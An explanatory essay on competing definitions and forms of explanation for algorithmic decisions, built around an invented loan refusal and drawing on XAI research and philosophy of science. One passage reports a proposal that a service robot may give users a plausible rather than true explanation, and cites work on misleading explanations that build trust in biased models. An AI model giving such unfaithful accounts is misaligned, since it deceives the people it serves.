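# What counts as an explanation of an algorithmic decision: competing definitions and forms

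## A refused loan and the basic terms

An explanation of an algorithmic decision is an account of why a computer procedure produced a particular result about a person, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application or a flag on a patient's file. Computer scientists call the study of such accounts explainable AI, or XAI. Philosophers have argued about explanation for much longer, and several laws now require explanations of algorithmic decisions in some form. There is still no agreed definition. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, before offering their own.

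One small example, which is invented, will serve throughout. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

score = 4 × income − 6 × debt + 2 × years in current job

where income and debt are in units of €10,000, and lends to anyone who scores 10 or more. Anna earns €30,000 a year, owes €15,000 and has been in her job for one year. Her score is 12 − 9 + 2 = 5, and the lender turns her down.

When she asks why, a clerk could truthfully say that she scored 5 and needed 10, or that she owes a lot for someone on her income. The clerk could also name a change that would have got her the loan, point to a similar earlier applicant whom the lender also refused, or explain how the lender chose the number 6. These answers are all compatible, but a person who wanted one of them may get nothing from the rest. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call explanation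 "infinitely variable" for this reason. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, make the same point with the example of a journal whose software has rejected a paper. The editor could list the smallest edits that would get it accepted, say that any paper over ten pages in type below 11 points is rejected whatever its content, or say that only one in twenty papers that never cite the journal is accepted.

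### The vocabulary

The lender's formula and cut-off together make up a *model*, a computer procedure that turns facts about a case into a score or a decision. Those facts, here income, debt and years in the job, are the model's *features*. Its fixed numbers (the weights 4, −6 and 2, and the cut-off of 10) are its *parameters*. Someone could have chosen them by hand, but a training program usually sets the weights by fitting them to records of past borrowers.

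The *recipient* is the person who gets the explanation, such as Anna, the loan officer who has to deal with her, a developer looking for a bug, an auditor or a judge. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that no single technique can serve them all, because their purposes conflict. In their example, an applicant who hopes to qualify next year can't use the information that she would need to be younger, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs that information.

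An explanation is *local* if it concerns one decision and *global* if it concerns the model's general behaviour. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect customers to care mostly about local explanations, and developers, validators and regulators about global ones. Giving one in place of the other can mislead. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, imagines a credit model that generally gives half its weight to income, and an applicant for whom credit history was nevertheless decisive. A letter telling that applicant about the importance of income would describe the model accurately but give the wrong reason for the applicant's result.

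An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to follow how it works, as anyone can with the formula used to refuse Anna a loan. When nobody can follow a model, a developer can apply a separate method afterwards to produce a *post-hoc explanation*. The developer often builds a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the complex one, and explains the surrogate instead.

The explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning true of how the original model reached or would reach its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that it can never be entirely faithful. If a surrogate matched the original everywhere, the lender would not need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the original on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%. By itself, this is mostly a problem for global explanations, since the lender can run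 both models on any one applicant and check whether they agree.

Rudin's other objection is more damaging because it applies even where the surrogate and the original model agree. Two models can give the same output using different features. A surrogate for software that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history may rely on race and still imitate the software well, because race correlates with age and criminal history in the data. Suppose, similarly, that nearly everyone in the lender's files with large debts also rents. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse tenants" would then match the formula on most applicants. But a letter telling Anna she was refused because she rents would be false, because the formula does not use housing.

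Freiesleben and König are more forgiving. They reply that an explanation has to be simple, so it will leave out some aspects of a complex model, and that this is not a fault. Their defence works if the recipient knows which aspect the explanation describes. "Our model refuses most tenants" would be a true summary of the lender's outputs, and Rudin would accept it as a summary but object to calling it an explanation.

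Philosophers also distinguish the thing explained, the *explanandum*, from whatever explains it, the *explanans*, and require some link between the two. Freiesleben and König report that on the dominant accounts this link is causal, meaning that the explanans must make a difference to the explanandum. Anna's refusal is an explanandum, and her debt, together with the weight of −6, could be part of an explanans. People easily swap one explanandum for another without noticing, for example by moving from why the formula refused Anna to why people with debts fail to repay loans. The second question is about the world rather than the formula. A perfectly faithful account of the model may not answer it, or may describe a model that is wrong about borrowers.

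### Three things one may want explained

Górski lists what an "explanation" of a credit score could include under European consumer law. The list starts with a bare notice that an AI system took part, continues with the data the lender used and their effect in general or in the particular case, and ends with the complete set of formulas. The items differ both in detail and in what they explain. Anna might want an explanation of this decision, of how the lender's model scores everybody, or of why the lender uses such a model at all and why it uses this one.

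Selbst and Barocas show why a full account of a model does not explain why its developers chose its rules. From a description of the rules, Anna can learn that each €10,000 of debt lowers her score by six points, but not why the figure is six. For that she would need to know which past borrowers the developers learned from, what they counted as a bad loan, and which alternatives they tried and dropped, none of which appears in the formula. People usually rely on intuition instead, and think the rule is fair because debt sounds relevant. Intuition doesn't help when a model uses something odd but predictive, such as the fruit a person eats for breakfast. Selbst and Barocas conclude that one then has to examine how the developers built the model, which requires that they kept records.

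Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, treat the choice to use a model as a question about everyone it might score. The question is partly statistical. Developers estimate a model's reliability by testing it on cases kept out of training, and on this approach its track record counts even if no one can follow how it works. The question also has a moral part, which includes whether the model predicts the right thing. For instance, developers who want to find the sickest patients may train a model to predict health costs, which can be a poor measure of need.

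If that is right, a lender could answer either question without answering the other. It could defend an opaque model by its record but have nothing to tell Anna about her own refusal, or explain her refusal in full but be unable to defend the formula. In Huang and Grote's account, developers and lenders must show that a model is reliable, whereas an applicant who contests a decision has to find the error herself. They note that the philosopher Dishaw holds the opposite view, that justifying an algorithmic decision requires giving the reasons for that particular decision.

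### Why this formula is an easy case

Selbst and Barocas name four mathematical properties that make a model easier to follow, and the lender's score has all of them. It is linear, so an extra €10,000 of income adds four points for every applicant. It is monotonic, so more debt never raises the score. It is continuous, so a small change in a feature makes a small change in the score, though the decision itself changes abruptly at 10 points. It also has only three features. A person can therefore work through the whole model in her head for any applicant, which Selbst and Barocas regard as a minimum requirement for understanding a model.

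Logistic regression became the lending industry's standard method by the 1990s and remains so in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026). It adds up weighted features, much as Anna's lender does, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert the sum into a probability of default. Regulators like it because each weight belongs to a risk factor that they can check. Unlike Anna's lender, real lenders often sort each feature into bands first, so a small pay rise may not change the score.

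Other methods don't give the lender a table of weights to show a regulator. Boosted trees add together the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. Neural networks pass the features through many layers of non-linear arithmetic, often with more parameters than there were cases to learn from. In both, the effect of an extra €10,000 of debt on the output depends on everything else about the applicant, and no single parameter records it. Large language models, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters, also pick each next word partly by a random draw, so the same application can produce different outputs on different runs.

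The newest methods in credit scoring are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets on credit defaults, and two of these networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, did best on average. A lender using such a network feeds in the records of past borrowers alongside the new application, without changing the network's parameters. The answer to "Why was Anna refused?" would then be spread across those parameters and the whole table of other people's loans.

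Whether lenders need such models is disputed. Rudin holds that complex models often do no better than simple ones when the data are well-prepared tables of meaningful features. The evidence from credit is mixed. Kanziga and colleagues compared models by AUC, which measures how well a model ranks defaulters above other borrowers (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On Taiwanese credit-card data, boosted trees beat logistic regression by about 0.056. On East African data, where the task was to predict who has a bank account, the gap was about 0.02. Repeatedly cleaning and reworking the data, as Rudin recommends, might remove some of this advantage, but a gap of 0.056 would matter to a lender with a large loan book.

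Size also affects what a computer can calculate about a model. Barceló and colleagues proved this for models with yes/no features. For a linear model, a program can quickly find the smallest number of features that must be flipped to reverse a decision, even when there are very many features. For neural networks this problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids an explosive search in the worst case. The smallest set of features that guarantees the decision by itself is also quick to find for linear models, but for neural networks this problem is even harder than the first. These theorems concern worst-case computation, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that they capture what people find understandable.

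Even linear models are easy to explain only for some questions. Counting how many of the possible applicants who share certain features would get the loan is as hard for them, by the same measure, as for neural networks. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that, in a linear model, the smallest set of features that settles one applicant's case is quick to find, but the smallest set that settles every applicant's case is computationally intractable to find. This doesn't matter with three features, which anyone could work through on paper, but it might with three hundred. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that a combination of linear models or decision trees is also harder to explain, in this computational sense, than a single one.

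### Transparency, interpretability and justification

People often use these three words as if they meant explanation.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of work on language models, defines transparency as developers disclosing the parameters and letting users observe the system's other functions. A lender could publish every parameter of a neural network without helping Anna understand why she was refused. Selbst and Barocas make the same complaint about source code, which helps only people trained to read it.

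Interpretability is a property of a model, while an explanation is something one person gives another. *GFGE* (2026) identifies three rival positions on how the two relate.

A justification gives reasons why a decision was right or permitted. Huang and Grote apply the word to the use of a whole model, but most writers apply it to single decisions as well. Freiesleben and König distinguish justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes 2026) similarly distinguishes how a decision came about from what makes it acceptable. Górski thinks that consumers mainly need justification. He points out that people expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, not a report of which neurons fired. However, a good reason may have played no part in the decision. If the lender's software had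 rejected Anna because a clerk mistyped her date of birth, the lender could still send her a letter citing her debts, which would be a good reason to refuse the loan.

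## How definitions and catalogues of explanation differ

Whether that letter would count as an explanation depends on the definition. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, collected earlier definitions and found no agreement even on what sort of thing an explanation is. Some authors mean a surrogate, which in Anna's case could be a second formula. Others mean the set of features that contributed to an output, which could be a list reading "debt, income". Still others mean an assignment of causal responsibility, such as the statement that her debts were to blame for the refusal, or a measure of how well people can understand the reasons for a decision, which could be a grade for clarity.

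The definitions in the table below come from researchers with different aims and backgrounds. Doshi-Velez and Kim (*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2017) wrote for researchers who build models, and defined only interpretability because a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". Miller (*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, 2017) drew on psychology and philosophy. Chari, Gruen and colleagues (*Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, 2020) were designing software for health care. Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow (*Defining Explanation in an AI Context*, 2020) wanted a program that could explain any opaque model. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2021) wrote for NIST, the American standards agency. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (*In Terms of Explainability*, 2026) work in requirements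 engineering, the field concerned with specifying what software must do.

| Source | Definition | Must it be true of the model? | Must anyone understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretability is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" | Not stated | Yes, a human |
| Miller | The search for an event's causes, the result of that search, and the passing on of the result | Implied, since it names causes | The person told should learn enough to understand the causes |
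| Chari and colleagues | An "account of the system, its workings" and the knowledge it uses | Implied | It must suit the end user's understanding and needs |
| Verma and colleagues | A "representation of fair and accurate assessments" that transfers relevant knowledge | Yes | Yes, the recipient |
| Palacio and colleagues | "The process of describing one or more facts" in a way that helps someone understand | Yes, it starts from facts such as the model's parameters | It must help a human |
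| Phillips and colleagues | "Evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process" | No | No |
| Leue and colleagues | "Provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to understanding | Yes | Yes, a representative of a target group |

The definitions also differ on what is being explained. Miller writes about events, such as Anna's refusal. Phillips and colleagues include the whole process behind an output, including the documentation and training data. Palacio and colleagues start from low-level facts about the model and treat working out what those facts mean as a separate step, which they call interpretation. In their scheme, the statement that debt has a weight of −6 is part of the explanation, while the conclusion that the lender considers debt risky is part of the interpretation.

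Phillips and colleagues deliberately left truth and intelligibility out of their definition so that it would be broad enough for every kind of system. They made accuracy and intelligibility separate principles for explanations to meet. They can therefore call a false letter to Anna an inaccurate explanation, while Verma and colleagues would have to say that it is not an explanation.

Leue and colleagues first define an explanation as information that contributes to someone's understanding. They later tighten the definition by adding "provably correct" and "measurably", after considering a hypothetical case in which the driver of an emergency vehicle asks a traffic system for a safe way across a junction. Yet they concede that these qualities are "not necessary for explanations", and say they want to exclude explanations based on false information because they are undesirable.

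Whether a false explanation still counts as an explanation is partly a dispute about words, since both sides want explanations to be true. But the wording matters when a rule requires only "an explanation", because a lender who sends a false one would satisfy the rule under the NIST definition. Leue and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a correct explanation must be deducible from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. They admit that a completely correct model of the surroundings is a problem. Taken literally, their definition would probably rule out most post-hoc explanations of neural networks.

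Small differences in wording also affect how much understanding an explanation must produce, and in whom. Leue and colleagues compare four earlier definitions from their field. For Köhl and colleagues, an explanation makes any representative of a target group understand the matter, while for Chazette it only has to contribute to the recipient's understanding. If the lender tells Anna that her debts lowered her score but not by how much, that contributes something to her understanding, but she still can't see why she fell short. Because Köhl's definition refers to a group, a letter that a typical applicant would understand might count as an explanation even if Anna can't follow it.

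The recipient's expertise also affects what an explanation contains. In an example from Verma and colleagues, a patient gets a one-line reason for a treatment and an expert gets the medical details. In their example of a refused bank loan, however, the novice gets detailed reasons and the expert gets a short answer.

Researchers who test explanations on users mostly define them in terms of understanding. In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 papers and counted the main keywords in their definitions of XAI, explanation and explainability. "Understand" appeared 31 times. The closest keyword to truth was "accuracy", which appeared twice and may refer to the model's accuracy. Some researchers may have left truth out of their definitions because they took it for granted.

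### Four hard cases

Suppose the lender gives Anna its full source code. She could probably follow the code for her formula, but not for a neural network. Phillips and colleagues would call the code an accurate explanation in both cases, though it would fail their principle of intelligibility for most applicants. Under definitions that require understanding, the same code can be an explanation for a developer but not for Anna. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) gives an extreme example. Any ordinary program could print the contents of its memory at every instruction. The printout would accurately record how the program reached its output, but nobody could use it except on the most trivial problems.

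"Your score was too low" has the opposite fault. It is true and easy to understand, and it might be news to an applicant who suspected that the lender had lost her file, but it leaves out why Anna scored 5. Chari and colleagues could reject it for ignoring her "current needs", and Verma and colleagues for not transferring relevant knowledge, if someone has found out what she wants to know. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, would say it lacks completeness, meaning that it doesn't cover enough of the model's behaviour for its intended use. Their example is a heat map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the map adds nothing about risk or diagnosis, it doesn't help her decide what to do.

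The letter telling Anna that the lender refused her because she rents is fluent but false. Verma's and Palacio's definitions exclude it, the NIST definition admits it, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording has no clause about truth. Sheh and Monteath think the answer should depend on the use. If a service robot does something surprising, they would let it replace the true explanation with a plausible one that the user will accept, as long as it fits the behaviour the user is likely to see. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they want the true reason. They also point out that the recipient may be unable to tell which kind of explanation she has received.

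Lakkaraju and Bastani, in *How do I fool you?*, warn that explanations of this kind can mislead people into trusting a biased model. But plausible explanations don't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to judge, with help from an AI, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants who saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but unfaithful, were less likely to follow the AI, and participants in general leaned towards their own intuitions.

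The last case is an empty sentence that still satisfies the reader, such as "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria." *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) provides the classic evidence that such sentences work. In its field experiments, a person asked others at a photocopier to let them go first. 60% agreed when the person gave no reason, 94% when the person gave a real reason, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone waiting.

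These figures are for a small favour, and letting someone go first differs from accepting an explanation for being refused a loan. The result is also less secure than its fame suggests. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counted 1,514 citations of the paper, including unsceptical ones in applied journals. It also pointed to a partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984). In the first of its four studies, with 82 people, compliance depended on the kind of reason the experimenter gave, so people were apparently listening to it.

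In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and Krémer (2019) divided 30 people into three groups, who used a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a real explanation or a "placebic" one, which conveyed no information. The placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. With so few people, the study could have missed a sizeable difference, and it measured trust, which people can have without understanding the system. Still, it suggests that including a placebo group, as drug trials do, is a sensible precaution. Ooge, Kato and Verbert included one in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, when they tested explanations on 37 adolescents using a mathematics website. Without a placebo group, researchers can't tell whether users responded to what an explanation contained or merely to getting one.

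The content of an explanation does matter in some settings. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier and found that they underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. This counts against the idea that any explanation will do. But a faithful explanation of a model with strange methods may also make little sense to people, and so could lead them to underestimate the model's accuracy.

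Asking the recipient whether she is satisfied is a poor way to apply a definition that depends on her understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two better tests. In the first, a person sees an explanation and a new case, and has to predict the model's output. In the second, she has to work out what change would produce a different output. Suppose an applicant earns €40,000, owes €10,000 and has been in her job for two years. With the formula, Anna can calculate a score of 16 − 6 + 4 = 14 and predict that the applicant will get the loan, but with only the empty sentence she has to guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest asking people which of two explanations they think is better, but an empty sentence might do well on that.

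### How often researchers define explanation at all

Moshkovitz and colleagues tried to measure how common formal definitions are. They collected 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes/no questions about each. Based on the model's answers, only 11% of the papers claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. In two neighbouring fields, the figure was 4% of relevant papers at a 2025 conference on language processing and none at one on computer vision. Of the 617 machine-learning papers, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, 56% tested whether explanations were faithful and 11% included a user study.

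The 11% is a rough figure. The researchers checked 25 of the model's more than 12,000 answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With about one check per question, they could learn almost nothing about the reliability of the answers on definitions in particular, and the error rate in the check was as large as the 11% itself. The question was also narrow, because it concerned what papers claim and would not have counted a careful definition in words, like most of those in the table above. The true share could easily be double, but most papers would still lack a formal definition.

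Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc methods, about 70% of them academics. The respondents named 40 methods in six classes. The most popular class was feature attribution, which gives each feature a weight, and its 24 mentions were spread over 16 methods. The team accepts that some of this variety may be legitimate, since people have different tasks. But the respondents' other answers suggest that users often lack a standard for choosing a method. About 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and more had picked a method because it was easy to implement (53%) than because rigorous research supported it (29%). Five of the 34 had not checked whether their explanations were correct but expected them to be, because the explanations matched what they already thought. Three quarters said the methods had helped significantly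 or moderately, although people who had found them useful may have been more likely to respond.

### The Explanation Ontology

Another approach is to list the kinds of explanation. Chari and colleagues drew up nine types from computer science, philosophy and the social sciences, each with a question that a health-care worker might ask. These types are the basis of the Explanation Ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary with conditions that let a program infer an explanation's type. A later paper, *Explanation Ontology*, adds six types taken from Zhou and colleagues. The answers to Anna in this table are invented.

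| Type | What the lender might tell Anna |
|---|---|
| Case-based | We also refused an earlier applicant with much the same income and debts. |
| Contextual | We raised our cut-off this spring because money was tight. |
| Contrastive | We refused you and not your sister, who earns the same, because you owe more. |
| Counterfactual | With debts of €5,000 you would have scored 11 and got the loan. |
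| Everyday | People who already owe a lot struggle to repay another loan. |
| Scientific | Studies of borrowers link high debt to default. |
| Simulation-based | We simulated your budget with this loan, and you often ran out of money. |
| Statistical | A quarter of past borrowers with your income and debts defaulted. |
| Trace-based | 12 for income, minus 9 for debt, plus 2 for your job makes 5, which is below 10. |
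| Data (added later) | We used your income, debt and years in the job, and set the weights from past loans. |
| Rationale (added later) | Your debts are too high for your income. |
| Safety and performance (added later) | We tested the formula on loans that we had not used to build it. |
| Impact (added later) | You will have to wait six months before you can apply again. |
| Fairness (added later) | We checked whether the formula treats men and women alike. |
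| Responsibility (added later) | Our credit team runs the formula, and you can ask them to review the decision. |

A *contextual* explanation refers to something that affected the result other than the explicit inputs and output, such as the user's situation or the wider environment. In the ontology paper's example, a program recommends spiced cauliflower soup because of the season. Anna's formula takes only three inputs, so context could have affected her result only through the people who set the weights and the cut-off.

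An *everyday* explanation appeals to the recipient's general knowledge of how the world works. Chari and colleagues give the example of explaining why staff should wear gloves with high-risk patients. A *scientific* explanation cites the results of rigorous methods, such as a theory, mechanism, model or set of measurements. Both can make a rule look reasonable without being faithful to the system that applied it. The formula contains only a weight of −6, not the studies or common sense that might justify it. Chari and colleagues define an explanation as an account of the system and the knowledge it uses, so a scientific explanation of Anna's refusal would meet their definition only if the lender had used the cited studies to build the formula.

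A *simulation-based* explanation reports what happens when an imitation of a system or process is run. It answers questions such as "What would happen if this recommendation is followed?" A simulation of Anna's budget would show her the likely consequences of borrowing, but not why she scored 5. If the lender simulated its own formula with different inputs, the result would be hard to distinguish from a counterfactual explanation.

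These types overlap because the list sorts explanations in several ways. Case-based, scientific and statistical explanations differ in their content, while contrastive and counterfactual ones answer different questions. Everyday and rationale explanations suit particular audiences, and the ontology paper describes rationale explanations as meant especially for lay users. Fairness and responsibility explanations have their own subject matter and could take almost any form. The lender might tell Anna, "Ben has your income and has been in his job as long as you, but he owes only €5,000, so he scored 11 and we accepted him." This explanation cites an earlier case, contrasts two outcomes and lets Anna infer what would have happened if she had owed less.

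Chari and colleagues accept the overlap. They note that simulations can have statistical and trace-based elements, and they want designers to build hybrid explanations. But overlap makes the types less useful for classification, and some of the ontology's results are odd. When the developers applied it to a credit-approval system, they found data, case-based and contrastive explanations. The "data" explanation answered the question of what the approval rules were, which most people would expect under another heading.

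The formal conditions in *Explanation Types*, on the Explanation Ontology website, separate the types even less well. Counterfactual and data explanations have identical conditions, and so do everyday, fairness, impact, rationale, responsibility, and safety and performance explanations. This may be a copying error, since the plain-English conditions differ, but a program using the published formal conditions could not distinguish Anna's counterfactual from a description of the lender's data.

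Sheh and Monteath avoid this difficulty by using three separate scales instead of a single list, so an explanation can have a place on all three without conflict. They ask whether an explanation comes from the decision process itself or from outside it, whether it covers only how the model uses features or also how training produced the model, and whether it concerns particular decisions or conveys something more general. The trace of Anna's score comes from the process itself, covers only how the model uses features, and concerns one decision. The scales don't include whether the recipient can understand the explanation, because Sheh and Monteath deliberately left out aspects that other authors had already covered.

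## What philosophers' theories of explanation would accept

Sorting explanations into types or onto scales doesn't settle what makes something an explanation. Philosophers of science have argued about that since the 1940s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they mostly had in mind explanations of why things happen, in science or in ordinary life, and not of what a word means or how to bake a pie. Anna's question is also about why something happened. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) reports that philosophers have not agreed on a single account. Still, each theory sets a definite condition for what counts as an explanation, and each has a well-known difficulty. Most of these difficulties also arise with the lender's formula.

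### Deriving the refusal

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, set four conditions for an explanation. The statement of what happened must follow logically from the statements that explain it. The explaining statements must include general laws that the derivation needs, must be testable at least in principle, and must be true. In one of their examples, a mercury thermometer is plunged into hot water, and the mercury first drops and then rises. The glass warms and expands before the mercury does, and the laws of thermal expansion, together with the facts about the thermometer, entail both movements.

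Anna's refusal seems to fit, because the formula, the cut-off and her three figures together imply that she scores 5 and that the lender turns her down. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that explanation and prediction have the same form, so an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have predicted the event. They therefore considered "the car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" an incomplete explanation. "We refused you because of your debts" is incomplete in the same way, since the lender accepts plenty of people with debts. A letter that gave Anna the formula, the cut-off and her figures would be complete.

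A printout of an entire neural network would also count as an explanation on Hempel's account. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) accept this in *What is Interpretability?* For a network that classifies medical images, they say that an explanation of Hempel's kind would list every weight and connection, along with the values of the image. In their view, complexity can make an explanation harder to understand but can't stop it being an explanation. A lender with a billion-parameter network already has the laws that a scientist would have to work to find, so it could give Anna a derivation of its decision by sending her all the parameters and her own application.

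Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the claim that opaque models are explainable is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" just means whatever produced the output, and false if it means a true description that someone can always supply. He argues that it is false partly because nobody can verify the weights, as training could have reached many equally accurate settings. This is unconvincing, since a lender can read the weights in the file it runs, even if training could have produced others. His better point is that even with all the weights in view, nobody can see how they connect an applicant's features to the result, though Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions don't require anyone to see that.

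Páez also denies that a model is a law. Hempel distinguished laws from accidental truths, such as that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald, which doesn't explain why any of them is. He wanted laws to be general in form and to avoid mentioning particular things. The lender's formula is hard to classify because it covers every possible applicant, including people who will never apply, but belongs to one lender, who could change it. A strict reader of Hempel might have to say that the formula explains nothing, and would then have trouble accounting for explanations in biology and economics, where many useful generalisations have exceptions or hold only locally.

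The best-known objections concern derivations that meet all the conditions and still don't explain. From the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun, one can derive the length of its shadow. One can just as easily derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same thing happens with the loan. Someone who knows that Anna scored 5, owes €15,000 and has been in her job for one year can rearrange the formula:

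income = (5 + 9 − 2) / 4 = 3

So she earns €30,000. The premises are true and the derivation needs the formula, so if the formula and her figures explain her refusal, the same conditions imply that her score helps explain her income. But it doesn't, because she earns €30,000 only because her employer pays her that. Her score would give someone who saw it and did the calculation a reason to believe that she earns €30,000, but it wouldn't explain why she does.

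The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave another famous example. No man who regularly takes birth-control pills gets pregnant, John Jones regularly takes them, and therefore John Jones doesn't get pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills aren't the reason he doesn't get pregnant. The lender could similarly write to Anna, "We refuse everyone who scores below 10 and applies on a Tuesday." If she applied on a Tuesday, her refusal follows from this true statement. But the day made no difference, and the letter may lead her to waste time applying again on a Wednesday.

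Philip Kitcher tried to keep derivation but exclude such cases. On his account, good explanations derive as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. This excludes deriving incomes from credit scores, which would add a pattern but no new facts, because people's working lives already account for their incomes and most people have no score from this lender. However, his account doesn't work where the backward pattern covers as much as the forward one. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' present positions from their future ones as easily as the reverse, yet most people think only the earlier positions explain the later ones.

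### Probabilities and processes

Salmon's first remedy was to admit only factors that change the probability of the outcome. Within a group *A*, a factor *C* is statistically relevant to an outcome *B* if

P(*B* | *A* and *C*) ≠ P(*B* | *A*)

The pills fail this test among men, because their probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills. A full explanation on this theory gives the probability of the outcome in the whole group, divides the group into classes with different probabilities that no further factor would split, and says which class the person belongs to.

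Suppose the lender refuses 40% of applicants. The theory now rightly excludes Tuesdays from the explanation. But only two classes remain, because the lender refuses everyone who scores below 10 and nobody else, and no further fact about an applicant changes either probability. Anna would learn that the lender refuses 40% of applicants, that these are the applicants who score below 10, and that she is one of them. This is hardly better than "Your score was too low." The explanation also excludes her debt, which makes no further difference to the probability once her score is below 10. The lender could tell her more by writing out the formula to describe the low-scoring class, but the theory doesn't require it to.

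The theory is better suited to uncertain outcomes, such as whether a borrower defaults. Hempel had allowed statistical explanations only when they made the outcome highly probable. On his account, if a quarter of borrowers with Anna's figures default, compared with a tenth of all borrowers, those figures cannot explain why one of them defaulted, because default was still unlikely. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, writes that high probability has "no particular virtue" and that what matters is getting the probabilities right. He accepted the odd consequence that the same facts explain why one borrower defaulted and why another with identical figures repaid. If the lender used a language model whose answers varied from run to run, the same facts would likewise explain a refusal on one run and an acceptance on the next.

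More seriously, probabilities don't settle what causes what. Debts may make people more likely to rent and also get them refused. Or high rents may put people into debt, which then gets them refused. Both accounts can fit the same statistics, but renting contributes to the refusals only in the second.

By 1984 Salmon had turned from statistics to physical processes. He defined a causal process as one that can carry a mark from place to place, as a baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow can't, because a change made to its shape at one point won't last by itself. Two processes interact when they meet and alter each other, as cars do in a collision. Explaining an event, on this account, means tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it, which for Anna would mean following her keystrokes through the lender's circuits.

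Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that a billiard ball carries chalk from the cue as well as momentum, and that nothing in Salmon's causal-process account identifies the momentum as what matters. Similarly, Anna's name passes through the circuits of the lender's computer along with her debt. Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested combining processes with statistical relevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this would work, because rival causal claims could still involve the same processes and the same relations of statistical relevance.

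The causal-mechanical approach still has followers in AI. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes it part of the definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of neural networks produce their outputs. Erasmus and colleagues treat the signals between a network's nodes as causal interactions. Páez thinks this is only an analogy, since the signals are numbers. The physical processes take place in the chips, and describing those processes would help Anna even less than the weights would.

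### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's 2003 theory does better on these examples. Under this theory, an explanation of why *Y* has the value *y* must include a generalisation that relates changes in some variable *X* to changes in *Y*, and a statement that *X* has the value *x*. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give *y* when *X* is *x*, and must correctly give a different value of *Y* for at least one intervention on *X*. An intervention sets *X* independently of its usual causes and affects *Y* only through *X*.

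Lowering Anna's debt to €5,000 would get her the loan, so her debt helps explain the refusal. If a clerk replaced her score with a 10, her income would still be €30,000, so the score doesn't explain the income. Changing the day of her application or the name on it wouldn't affect the refusal, so neither helps explain it. The theory also excludes the false rule that the lender refuses tenants. If that rule were right, changing "tenant" to "owner" on Anna's form should get her the loan, but the formula would still give her a score of 5.

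Woodward's minimum condition gives no way to choose among the explanations that meet it. Anna would also have got the loan if, with her other figures unchanged, she had earned €42,500 or had been in her job for three and a half years. Her income and her short time in the job therefore each explain the refusal just as well as her debt does.

In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) revises an account he based on Woodward's theory in 2022. The 2022 version defines an explanation of a model's output as a rule that matches the model, within a chosen margin of error, on both the case in question and at least one case where the output differs. Telling Anna only that she would have got the loan with a debt of €5,000 is not an explanation by this standard, because it gives her no rule, although she might guess one.

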